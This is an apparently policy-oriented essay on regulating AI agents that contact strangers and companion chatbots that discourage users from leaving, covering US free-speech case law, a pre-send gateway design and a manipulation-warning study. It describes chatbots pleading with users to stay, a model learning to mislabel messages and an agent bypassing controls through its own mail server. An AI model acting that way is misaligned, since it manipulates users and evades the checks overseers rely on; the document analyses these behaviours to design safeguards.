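If every message carried a code identifying the agent's owner, a recipient could refuse that owner's messages once, and the refusal would still apply if the owner switched to a new agent or email address. A court could also use the code to find out whom to hold liable, without reconstructing how the agent reached its decision.

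The main objection to putting a permanent code on every message is privacy. Companies could compare records and learn that the same person had asked about a divorce lawyer, a debt adviser and a cancer clinic. A woman who used an agent to look for a women's shelter could be in danger if an abusive partner connected the enquiry to her. Requiring legal names would be worse for privacy, and most recipients don't need to know them.

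A platform could instead show each recipient a different code for the same owner. The plumber could block the owner by that code, but he and the cancer clinic could not tell from their codes that they had heard from the same person. Only the platform could connect the codes to the owner, and it would reveal the owner's name only under a court order. This protects users' privacy from recipients but not from the platform, which would have a detailed record of everyone its users' agents had contacted. The law would have to limit how long platforms kept that record and what else they could use it for.

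Voluntary credentials would also miss the worst senders, since anyone can run an agent without them. Mail providers could treat messages without credentials more suspiciously, as they already do with unauthenticated mail, but people who write their own emails don't have agent credentials either. If filters became too strict, those people might have to prove they were human before their messages could reach a stranger. It would be safer to require credentials only from platforms that run agents for many owners, and leave individual senders to ordinary spam filters.

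## Free-speech limits on these rules

Most rules on contact and exit restrict what someone may send, so a company in the United States can challenge them under the First Amendment. Since the 1940s, courts have been much more willing to enforce a recipient's own refusal than a ban the government imposes on everyone's behalf.

### Refusals at the door, in the mail and by phone

*Martin v. City of Struthers* (1943) concerned a Jehovah's Witness who knocked on doors in an Ohio steel town to hand out invitations to a religious meeting. The city fined her $10 for violating an ordinance against summoning residents to the door to give them leaflets. The city had sensible reasons, since many residents worked nights and slept during the day, and burglars sometimes posed as canvassers. The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down because it punished visitors even when the resident was glad to see them.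 The city could instead punish people who visited a home after the resident had told them not to.

In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let people stop mail from a particular sender. Anyone who received an advertisement they considered sexually provocative could have the Post Office order the sender to stop mailing them. No official could overrule the recipient's judgment, so people could use the law even against a dry-goods catalogue. Mail-order businesses argued that this violated their right to communicate. The Court replied that nobody has a right to "press even 'good' ideas on an unwilling recipient".

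A lower court had interpreted the law as stopping only similar advertisements. In *Rowan*, the Supreme Court held that the law stopped all further mail from the sender, partly because an official would otherwise have to read each new item and decide whether it was similar, which would look like censorship. The FCC had practical reasons for its recent move to opt-outs by category, but *Rowan* suggests that the First Amendment didn't require the move.

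Telemarketers challenged the Do Not Call Registry mainly because it blocked sales calls but not calls from charities or political campaigns. The Tenth Circuit's *Mainstream Marketing Services, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2004) upheld the registry under the relatively lenient test for commercial speech, which requires a restriction to directly advance a substantial government interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The telemarketers estimated that the average consumer had been getting 2.64 sales calls a week, or about 6.85 billion calls a year across the 50 million numbers then on the registry.

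The telemarketers suggested that people could instead refuse each company separately or buy call-blocking technology. The Tenth Circuit found that separate refusals let every seller call once and left consumers to keep records of whom they had refused. It also found that relying on technology would force consumers into "a technological arms race" with the industry. Both objections apply at least as well to AI agents, which can each send one email and word it differently for every recipient.

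*Barr v. AAPC* (2020) arose from an exception to the TCPA's ban on robocalls to mobile phones. Congress added the exception in 2015 for calls to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the government. Political consultants who wanted to make robocalls argued that favouring calls on one subject made the whole ban unconstitutional.

Laws that treat messages differently because of their content usually face strict scrutiny, so the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. Few laws meet that test. According to FIRE's *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants, Inc*, the trial court thought the law in that case did, because the government had a compelling interest in collecting its debts. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, but seven justices voted to remove only the exception for government debt collection and keep the ban. Shanor points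 out in *Opinion analysis* that the consultants won the constitutional argument but didn't get the practical result they wanted.

### Honouring "stop"

A law requiring agents to stop writing to people who have refused contact would very probably survive a challenge, because the recipient decides and no official has to judge the message. Such a law could probably cover noncommercial messages too, since the householders in *Martin* were free to turn away religious visitors. In 2005, another federal appeals court upheld an FTC rule that made professional fundraisers honour requests to stop calling on behalf of a charity. Congress could therefore give Rob Pike a right to refuse further thank-you notes from AI agents, even though CAN-SPAM probably doesn't.

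Platforms might object to the cost of checking every message against a suppression list. The mail-order businesses in *Rowan* made a similar complaint about deleting names from their mailing lists, and the Court rejected it.

A refusal that covers a whole platform is somewhat more open to challenge, because it blocks people the recipient has never heard from. One owner could complain that he lost the chance to write to a professor because somebody else's agent had annoyed her. If she chose to refuse every agent on the platform, her choice resembles a "No Solicitation" sign, which turns away callers she has never met. But if the law automatically applied a single "stop" to the whole platform, the government would have made that choice for her. A law would be safer if it required platforms to clearly offer both a narrower refusal and a platform-wide one, and let her pick.

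These decisions also relied heavily on the privacy of the home, which doesn't extend to a professor's university inbox. A court would probably still respect her refusal, but it might treat some recipients differently, such as a city councillor. A councillor who refused email from all AI agents might cut off constituents who use agents to write to her, and the First Amendment separately protects their right to petition the government.

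### A default ban on unprompted contact

If Congress forbade AI agents to contact anyone who hadn't agreed beforehand, the ban, like the Struthers ordinance, would stop some messages that recipients would have welcomed. Henry Shevlin, for example, replied to the agent that wrote to him. The Supreme Court called door-to-door leafleting "essential to the poorly financed causes of little people", and a cheap agent might serve the same purpose for a tenants' group that can't afford a mailing.

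Requiring people to ask for messages in advance can raise a constitutional problem. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to return a card before the Post Office would deliver foreign communist propaganda to them. That law singled out mail for its politics, which a general ban on agents would not do. But in February 2026, a federal judge blocked a more neutral default, a Virginia law that limited under-16s to one hour a day on each social media service unless a parent changed the setting. Kalau (2026), in *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*, reports that the judge thought the First Amendment challenge was likely to succeed.

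Courts sometimes accept a default chosen by the government, such as the TCPA's consent requirement for artificial-voice calls, which *Barr* left in place. In 1995, the Ninth Circuit upheld the TCPA's ban on such calls to homes because it restricted a method of calling rather than a message. In *Hill v. Colorado* (2000), the Supreme Court even upheld a consent rule that applied outdoors. Near a clinic entrance, people needed a passer-by's consent to come within eight feet to hand over a leaflet or offer counselling. Several justices have since criticised that decision, so relying on it is risky.

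The government could argue that a ban on agents also restricts only a method, because their users remain free to write the same messages themselves. The argument is good for phone calls, which interrupt people, but weaker for email, which arrives silently and can be filtered. A ban covering all unprompted email from agents would probably fail today. Before regulators created the Do Not Call Registry, they had about a decade of experience showing that having people refuse calls one company at a time didn't work. By contrast, the evidence about agents is mostly counts kept by a few recipients. A ban on sales emails alone would have a better chance, because courts would probably apply the more lenient test for commercial speech.

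Exemptions would make any ban harder to defend. Legislators would be tempted to exempt charities, political campaigns or the government, and a court could treat each exemption as favouring some content over other content.

Club for Growth faces this difficulty in its petition to exempt AI political calls, which compares them to the package-delivery calls the FCC already exempts. The group is right that political speech gets the strongest constitutional protection and that an exemption for deliveries favours one subject over others. But the consultants in *Barr* made much the same argument, and the Court responded by removing the exception for the favoured callers. A court that followed *Barr* might end the exemption for deliveries without creating one for politics. And if the FCC exempted only political calls, charities could make the same complaint.

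### Replies that make people feel guilty

Washington's and Oregon's clauses on what a companion chatbot may say to a departing minor are more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than any rule on repeat contact, because a court has to read the chatbot's reply to decide whether the operator broke them. "Please don't leave, I need you" may be unlawful, while "Enjoy your evening" is fine. Washington also bars statements designed to discourage breaks but allows statements that encourage them. An operator could argue that this is viewpoint discrimination, in which the government takes one side of a question. Courts are especially hostile to that.

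If a chatbot's output counts as protected speech, the states' rules would probably have to satisfy strict scrutiny, even though they are meant to protect children. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It held that games have the same protection as books and that studies correlating violent games with aggression did not prove that the games caused harm.

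The farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues show causation, but they tested adults and did not measure lasting harm. A state would need evidence that AI agents harm minors by pleading with them to stay.

A state would also have to explain why a less restrictive measure wouldn't work, such as a setting that lets users or their parents turn off an AI companion's pleas to stay. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 2000 when it struck down limits on sexually explicit cable channels, partly because households could ask their cable company to block the channels. A state could reply that a teenager who is attached to a companion won't look for the setting, but it would need to prove this.

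A narrower law would be easier to defend. It might cover only chatbots that threaten suicide if a minor leaves, where the risk of serious harm is more obvious, or only false statements made to get money, which states can already punish as fraud.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The first prominent ruling on this came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked to its chatbots for months, died by suicide. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that users have a right to receive what its chatbots write.

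Judge Anne Conway agreed in May 2025 that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she declined to hold at that early stage that the output was speech. She found that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) should qualify, but she did not rule out that they could. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision, and other judges don't have to follow it.

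A Georgia state court was more favourable to an AI company in *Walters v. OpenAI*, also decided in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely described a radio host as an embezzler, and he sued for defamation. The court rejected his claim, partly because a public figure must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. That rule comes from the First Amendment and protects speakers such as newspapers. The court applied it to OpenAI without directly deciding whether chatbot output is speech.

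The argument that a chatbot's output isn't speech at all seems unlikely to last. People write the chatbot's characters and instructions, and *Martin* recognised a right to receive information as well as distribute it. An adult who enjoys a story with a possessive character has an interest in reading it, even if a machine wrote the sentences.

It is less clear whether a particular reply expresses anything the operator wanted to say. In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a platform that leaves its decisions to AI is still expressing its own views. The less an operator had to do with a reply, the harder it is to claim the reply as the operator's speech, so an operator that says nobody designed an agent's plea for the user to stay weakens that claim. The operator could still rely on its users' right to receive the reply.

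### Challenges so far

No court appears to have ruled on a First Amendment challenge to a companion-chatbot law. Washington's and Oregon's restrictions have not taken effect yet, so lawsuits may still come.

In the closest case brought by an AI company, Elon Musk's xAI asked a federal judge to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary photographs into sexualised ones. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge refused, finding that the balance of interests heavily favoured the state. A critic in Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) objected to the weight the court gave to the company's delay of almost three months before suing. Because the decision rests on that delay and on the harm from sexualised images, it is a poor guide to how courts will treat rules on what a chatbot says when a user tries to leave.

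States have had less success regulating people who use AI to make their own political messages. In September 2026, a federal judge blocked Montana's law against undisclosed AI in political advertisements (Charles, 2026, *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes*). A rule requiring political callers to disclose that they use AI voices could face a similar challenge.

The First Amendment also limits laws that make companies say things. On 13 November 2026, the trade group NetChoice sued New York over a law requiring social media services to show mental-health warnings. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes the warnings as state-scripted messages meant to discourage people from using the services. A court had already blocked a similar measure in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

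Courts are more lenient toward laws that only require a business to disclose an uncontroversial fact about its product. A notice that a chatbot isn't human fits that description well. California's three-hour reminder is more open to a free-speech challenge because it also advises minors to take a break.

### Regulating conduct or product design

States can argue that they are regulating a business practice or a product and that any effect on speech is incidental. This argument is convincing for cancellation rules. A law requiring a cancel button to work applies regardless of anyone's message, and a discount offered to a departing subscriber is commercial speech, which states have more freedom to regulate.

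The *Garcia* ruling only partly supports the product argument for chatbots. Judge Conway let product-liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expression in it. A missing exit button or age check could be such a defect, but a chatbot message like "Please don't leave" looks much more like expression.

California has had some success defending its law on addictive feeds, which restricts personalised feeds for children unless a parent consents. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to block the law in August 2026, reasoning that such a feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not speech. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* adds that this was not the first refusal and that Meta, Google and TikTok were among the companies that lost.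 The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because a feed selects other people's posts, while a companion chatbot writes its own sentences.

Courts also disagree about how far states may go to protect minors online. The Sixth Circuit upheld Ohio's social media law for minors in June 2026, months after the Virginia judge ruled against a time limit. Masnick and Gellis cover the Ohio decision critically on Techdirt.

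A law could avoid some of these problems by regulating how companies train chatbots. For example, it might forbid developers from rewarding a model for the number of messages users send after saying goodbye. A regulator could check the reward without judging any of the chatbot's replies. The developer could still argue that training is how it decides what its characters say, but the state would have a better case than if it banned chatbots from expressing particular emotions.

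A state could also impose a duty to stop, like China's. Once a user asked to end the conversation, the chatbot would send nothing until the user wrote again. This duty would be easier to defend than a rule that allows one reply but bars it from including questions or reasons to stay, because that rule depends on the reply's content. An exception for suicide-crisis referrals would also depend on content, but preventing suicide is about as compelling an interest as a state can have.

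Requiring silence after a goodbye would also prevent a chatbot from wishing anyone good night. Legislators could instead require operators to let each user choose whether the chatbot may reply. That version would rest on the user's own refusal, as in *Rowan*, and would be the easiest to defend in court, but it wouldn't help users who never change the setting.

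## Building the rules into agents

The First Amendment restricts governments, not companies. An operator can stop its chatbot from pleading with adults to stay, and a platform can forbid its agents from emailing strangers, without having to defend either rule in court. How well such a rule works depends largely on where the company puts it. An instruction in the model's prompt, such as "don't write to people who have refused", works only if the model has a record of the refusal, identifies the person correctly and complies every time. The company relies much less on the model if every outgoing message must pass a check in ordinary software.

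### A check before sending

In this design, the agent can't send anything itself. It submits a draft to a gateway, a program that holds the platform's only connection to email, text and phone networks. The draft comes with the recipient's address, the channel, the purpose and the account of the person the agent is working for. The gateway then runs four checks.

1. Consent. The gateway looks for a record that the recipient agreed to this kind of message on this channel, such as appointment reminders by text. If it finds none, it applies the law for that channel and the recipient's location. It would block an artificial-voice call to a mobile phone, but let a sales email to a US address continue after adding the required notices. If it can't tell where the recipient lives, it should apply the stricter rule.
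2. Refusals. The gateway checks the suppression list immediately before sending, because the person may have refused after the agent wrote the draft. A refusal on one channel should normally block the others too, or an agent could respond to a refused email by sending a text.
3. The platform's total. The gateway counts the unprompted messages that all the platform's agents have recently sent this person, and blocks the draft if the total has reached the limit. It has to count each message on approval, not on delivery. Otherwise 40 agents that submitted drafts in the same second could each find a count of zero.
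4. Human approval. This check comes last so that nobody spends time on a message the gateway would block anyway. Users who have to approve everything will soon approve without reading, so the gateway should ask only about messages that could do real damage or that open contact with a stranger. The request should show the recipient and the full text, and the approval should lapse if the agent changes either.

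The table applies the checks to three messages.

| Check | Email offering a stranger a $20 fact-check | AI-voice call to a plumber's mobile about a leaking boiler | Midnight message from a companion app to its user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Passes in the US, fails in the EU | Fails, so the agent emails him instead | Fails unless the user asked for such messages |
| Refusals | Fails if she has refused pitches from the platform | The email fails if he has refused this user or all enquiries | Fails if the user ignored the last one |
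| Platform's total | Counts toward a low limit on pitches | The email counts toward a higher limit on enquiries | Counts toward a limit for each user |
| Human approval | The agent's owner approves it | The user approves the list of plumbers | Nobody approves it, so the other checks must be strict |

Kgomo argues that an agent's message should include verifiable information about whose authority the agent is using, what that authority permits and how to reach someone who can stop the agent. The gateway could add this from its own records, which would be more reliable than relying on the model's description of its permissions.

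The stated purpose of a message is the least reliable information the agent submits. An agent that needs $20 could label a pitch as a research question, and a model rewarded for getting messages through might learn to mislabel them even if no one intended it. A separate model should assign the purpose, and staff should read a random sample of its decisions.

An agent that can run its own programs might also bypass the gateway. The one that emailed Bruce Schneier, for example, could have used its own mail server. The platform therefore has to close every other outgoing route. It should also hold messages whenever the suppression list is unavailable, since delaying a sales pitch does little harm.

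### Handling an exit signal

The system has to recognise the signal, close the conversation, cancel what it has planned and record the refusal.

Software that recognises typed goodbyes can raise many false alarms because most messages aren't goodbyes. Suppose it catches 95 percent of goodbyes and wrongly flags 2 percent of other messages. If people send 20 messages in each conversation and say goodbye in 12 percent of conversations, 1,000 conversations contain 20,000 messages, of which 120 are goodbyes. The software catches 114 of those but also flags about 398 other messages, so more than three quarters of its alerts are wrong.

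The response to an alert therefore has to be harmless when the alert is wrong. A chatbot that closed the window would cut people off in the middle of a conversation. It should instead send at most one closing message, with no new topic, no question and no reason to stay, and then wait. If the user has asked something, the message can answer it. Someone who wanted to know how to say goodbye in Korean gets the answer and can carry on typing. (A crisis referral or a notice about unsaved work needs an exception.)

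The scheduled messages a system should cancel depend on what the person said. A user who says good night probably still wants the 8 a.m. reminder she asked for, but the chatbot should drop any follow-up it scheduled on its own. If she says "Stop messaging me", the chatbot should cancel both, and its closing message can mention the reminder so that she can restore it. When a recipient refuses contact, the system should cancel every queued message to that person, including those it has handed to other agents.

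The system should then record the refusal in the list that the gateway checks, along with its date, its scope and the person's exact words. It doesn't need the rest of the conversation. If the person later asks the company to erase their data, the company still has to keep enough to recognise their address, perhaps as a hash, or it may write to them again. The UK's data-protection regulator recommends keeping a minimal record for this purpose.

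### How refusals get lost

A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. When a task runs for weeks, the agent's software drops or summarises older messages and can lose a refusal in the process. A new session may start with no memory of the old one. Storing refusals outside the model solves most of this problem, as long as restoring an old backup doesn't replace the current suppression list with an outdated one.

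A summary can leave out a refusal even within one task. Suppose an agent assigns several sub-agents to find customers. A professor tells one of them never to write again, but it reports only "no sale", which the main agent could reasonably read as a reason to try a different pitch. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, requires sub-agents to work under limits at least as strict as the main agent's and to honour shutdown instructions (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). Those rules extend the main agent's limits to its sub-agents, but sub-agents also need to report refusals to the main agent.

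A recipient's own agent may also refuse further contact, for example by replying that its user wants no more pitches. Developers train models to distrust instructions in incoming text, because attackers hide commands there. Microsoft's draft gives tool outputs, web content and messages from other AI systems no authority by default, as Hennis explains in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (2026). This is a sensible defence, but an agent that applied it literally could ignore "don't write to me again" as untrusted text.

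Refusals should be an exception, since obeying a false one usually means only that a message isn't sent. They still need some protection against forgery. The gateway could accept a refusal only from the address concerned or from an agent with credentials for that address, and its confirmation could include a link to reverse the refusal.

An operator can test the whole process with inboxes it controls. It would place the addresses where its agents will find them, refuse the first message in varied wording and watch for further messages from any agent. The pitch that Kgomo received from an iLands agent ended with "no is a complete answer", but as he points out, only what happens after a refusal can show whether it ends the contact. As in an audit of goodbyes, 299 refusals with no further messages would rule out a failure rate of 1 percent or more.

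### What developers have published

The main developers have published more about engagement and dependence than about messages to strangers. OpenAI's Model Spec outlines the "intended behavior" of its models (OpenAI, 2025). The October 2025 version prohibited models from encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. It also required autonomous work to have an agreed scope, which can cover effects on third parties, and a point at which it must stop unless a person renews it. The scope could rule out emailing strangers, but only if someone included that restriction.

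OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a further commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue. OpenAI acknowledges that such commitments go beyond "directly measurable model behavior". Outsiders can count how often ChatGPT ends an answer with a teaser, but they can't see whether OpenAI rewarded the model for teasers in training.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar aim. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, so that people return because it helps them and not out of compulsion. The constitution accepts reliance that users would endorse on reflection, such as asking for finished code without wanting to learn to program. It also asks Claude not to harm or deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for. An honest $20 pitch to a stranger does not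 obviously do either, and the constitution does not appear to have a specific rule on unsolicited email.

Microsoft has drafted a code of conduct for AI models, which Revell (2026) describes in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. The code's most useful rule for unprompted contact is that autonomous work must have an agreed stopping condition, after which a model may not continue or restart without renewed authorisation. Models also may not expand their own goals, so an agent asked only for a market report could not decide by itself to start selling it. They must fail at a task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code.

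The clauses that Hennis and Gibson describe mostly concern control by authorised people, who do not include a stranger who replies "stop". The draft also covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, not other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned to revise it before using it to guide development in 2027.

Personal agents also have notification settings. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks let users choose push notifications or email, or turn both off. Anyone can check whether these settings work, but they protect only the user. The reported permissions for Muse and Dots cover which accounts an agent can use and what it may do there. Neither Meta nor OpenAI appears to have published a limit on how many strangers one agent may contact, or on how many agents may contact the same stranger. The follow-up limits in Meta's leaked 2025 guidelines were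 much more precise, but they covered only a chatbot's own users, and Meta never publicly promised to follow them.

Few of these norms have published tests. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97 percent of a set of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50 percent for the previous version. OpenAI chose the conversations and used its own automated grading. In the independent benchmark by Huang and colleagues, which uses deliberately difficult messages, the latest Claude Opus model broke the rules in about 29 percent of checks, despite the constitution's aims. Neither test covers goodbyes, and no developer seems to have published a test of whether its agents stop writing to people who refuse contact.

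### AI Watchdog

A separate tool could protect users without relying on the chatbot's developer. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested an animated dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when it detects manipulation. Another AI model checks each exchange for five patterns: flattery, bias toward a brand, claims to have human experiences, topics introduced without the user asking, and harmful advice.

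The researchers randomly assigned 150 US adults to five groups of 30. Everyone used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation. At ten of its 28 turns, the researchers instructed the chatbot to use one of the five patterns, and participants then chose whether to follow its suggestion. One group had no Watchdog. Two groups got a briefing on the patterns beforehand, and one of those also had to write an example of a manipulative message. The other two got warnings during the chat. One of these groups could dismiss the warnings, and the other had to answer them in writing before continuing.

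| Group | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| No Watchdog | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written answer | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning reduced compliance by a statistically significant amount. With 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed smaller benefits from the briefings, and it doesn't show that requiring a written answer made the warning worse. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that the warning requiring a written answer would work best.

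Participants could also flag any message they found manipulative, but 80 percent never flagged any of the ten. No version of the Watchdog significantly increased flagging or people's awareness of manipulation afterwards. The dismissible warning therefore changed what people did without making them noticeably better at spotting manipulation, which is a reason to doubt that teaching users about dark patterns will be enough.

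The Watchdog gave too many warnings. In the group with dismissible warnings, it flagged an average of nearly nine of the ten scripted manipulations but also about four other messages, so roughly a third of its warnings were about messages that weren't scripted to manipulate. Human coders found manipulation in only 2 percent of the supposedly neutral messages they sampled, which suggests that most of the extra warnings were false alarms. Warnings on nearly half of all messages may make people wary of everything the chatbot suggests. The hotel choice is better evidence of improved judgement. Half the people without a Watchdog picked the hotel the chatbot favoured, which cost more and had worse ratings, compared with 13 percent of those who got the dismissible warning.

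None of the ten manipulations was a plea to stay, and nobody had to pay for the hotel. A warning shown after the user says goodbye would also give them one more thing to read, so a tool for countering such pleas might do better to hide them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention SHIELD, a system that detects manipulative engagement in companion chatbots, but its developers tested it on invented single exchanges, not with real users.

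A tool like this has to read every message, including whatever people confide in an AI companion. In the experiment, the detection model ran on the researchers' server, but they argue that a finished product should run on the user's device, partly because its records could reveal who is easiest to steer. Participants who reported more trust in AI followed the chatbot's suggestions more often and noticed less manipulation.

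### Promises and the reward for longer use

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users and endorsed some of their harmful or delusional ideas. OpenAI's published Model Spec already included a rule against flattering users. The company later explained that some of its testers had felt the model was slightly off, but that users in small trials seemed to like it. The rule did not prevent the release, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days, far faster than a regulator could have acted.

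Operators may gain fairly little commercially from obstructing goodbyes. In the farewell experiments, the curiosity hook kept people for 82 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye. If users say goodbye in 12 percent of conversations, using the hook every time adds about ten seconds to the average conversation, or roughly 1 percent if conversations last 15 minutes. An operator could give that up without threatening its business. Teasers that lengthened every conversation by a minute would add nearly 7 percent, so operators are more likely to keep voluntary rules about goodbyes than voluntary rules about engagement in general. But a growth team may not want to give up even 1 percent, particularly if competitors keep it.

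Restraint in unprompted contact benefits the recipients, who aren't the platform's customers. A plumber who gets too many enquiries from agents has no subscription to cancel. The platform is harmed only if recipients complain publicly or mail providers start blocking its messages. iLands added its unsubscribe link after complaints, when many of the emails had already gone out.

Voluntary rules have advantages over legislation. They can protect adults and cover noncommercial messages, which US law mostly doesn't do, and a company can change them as soon as it finds a new problem in its logs. But the company can also drop them just as quickly, and they don't apply to agents that people run on their own servers.

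A published promise can become legally enforceable, though. If a company tells consumers that its chatbot never discourages them from leaving, and the chatbot does, the FTC can allege deception without proving that the discouragement is unfair. A vague promise is much harder to enforce this way. Hennis notes that Microsoft calls its draft a "north star", not a guarantee of present performance. Recipients and regulators could check whether a platform kept a promise to send nothing more after a refusal, which also gives companies a reason not to make that promise.

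Legislators could reduce that problem by requiring platforms to publish how many messages their agents sent to people who had already refused contact. Washington and Oregon already require companion chatbot operators to publish their crisis referrals. A platform with a working gateway would have the message count in its records.
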